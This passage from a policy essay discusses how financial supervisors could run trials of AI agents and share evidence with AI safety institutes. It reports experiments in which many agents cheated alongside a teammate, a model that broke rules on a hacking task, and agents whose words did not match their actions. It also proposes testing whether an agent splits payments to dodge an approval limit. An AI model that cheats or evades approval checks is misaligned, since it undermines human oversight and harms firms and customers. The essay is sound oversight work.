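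Such a trial could also show which controls work. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them about a teammate's cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. For payments, this suggests that an alert should reach the other agents before the payment system confirms the suspicious transaction.

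The firms would have to pay for the computing and agree on how to protect their software from each other. A harder problem is that small details can change the outcome. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how the system accepts work had a large effect on cheating, and no simulated market will match the real one in every such detail. A trial that finds no misconduct would therefore be weak evidence of safety. The trial is better suited to comparing controls, and the supervisor should repeat it with different instructions to see whether the same control still works best.

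### Sharing evidence with AI safety institutes

Financial supervisors understand payments and customers, while AI safety institutes know more about how advanced models fail, so each could use the other's evidence. For example, if AISI found that a new model tended to break rules on difficult tasks, the FCA could ask firms in live testing whether their agents used it.

The investigation of the July incident shows how such an exchange could work. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also giving METR, an independent testing organisation, access for its own review. Negotiating terms like these takes time, and financial data would need even more protection. Companies might also share less with an institute if they expected its findings to reach a regulator that can fine them.

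The best argument against relying on such evidence is that the institutes test models under unusual conditions. AISI switched off safeguards and set a very hard hacking task, and it cautions that it can't say how likely the same behaviour is elsewhere. A bank's agent with narrow permissions might never act this way. A good result from an institute also wouldn't show that the agent can interpret an insurance policy.

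Supervisors should therefore use the institutes' findings to decide what to test in finance. The gap between what models said and what they did is a good candidate. A tester could ask a treasury agent whether it may split a large payment to avoid needing approval, then give it an urgent invoice just above the approval limit and see whether it splits the payment.
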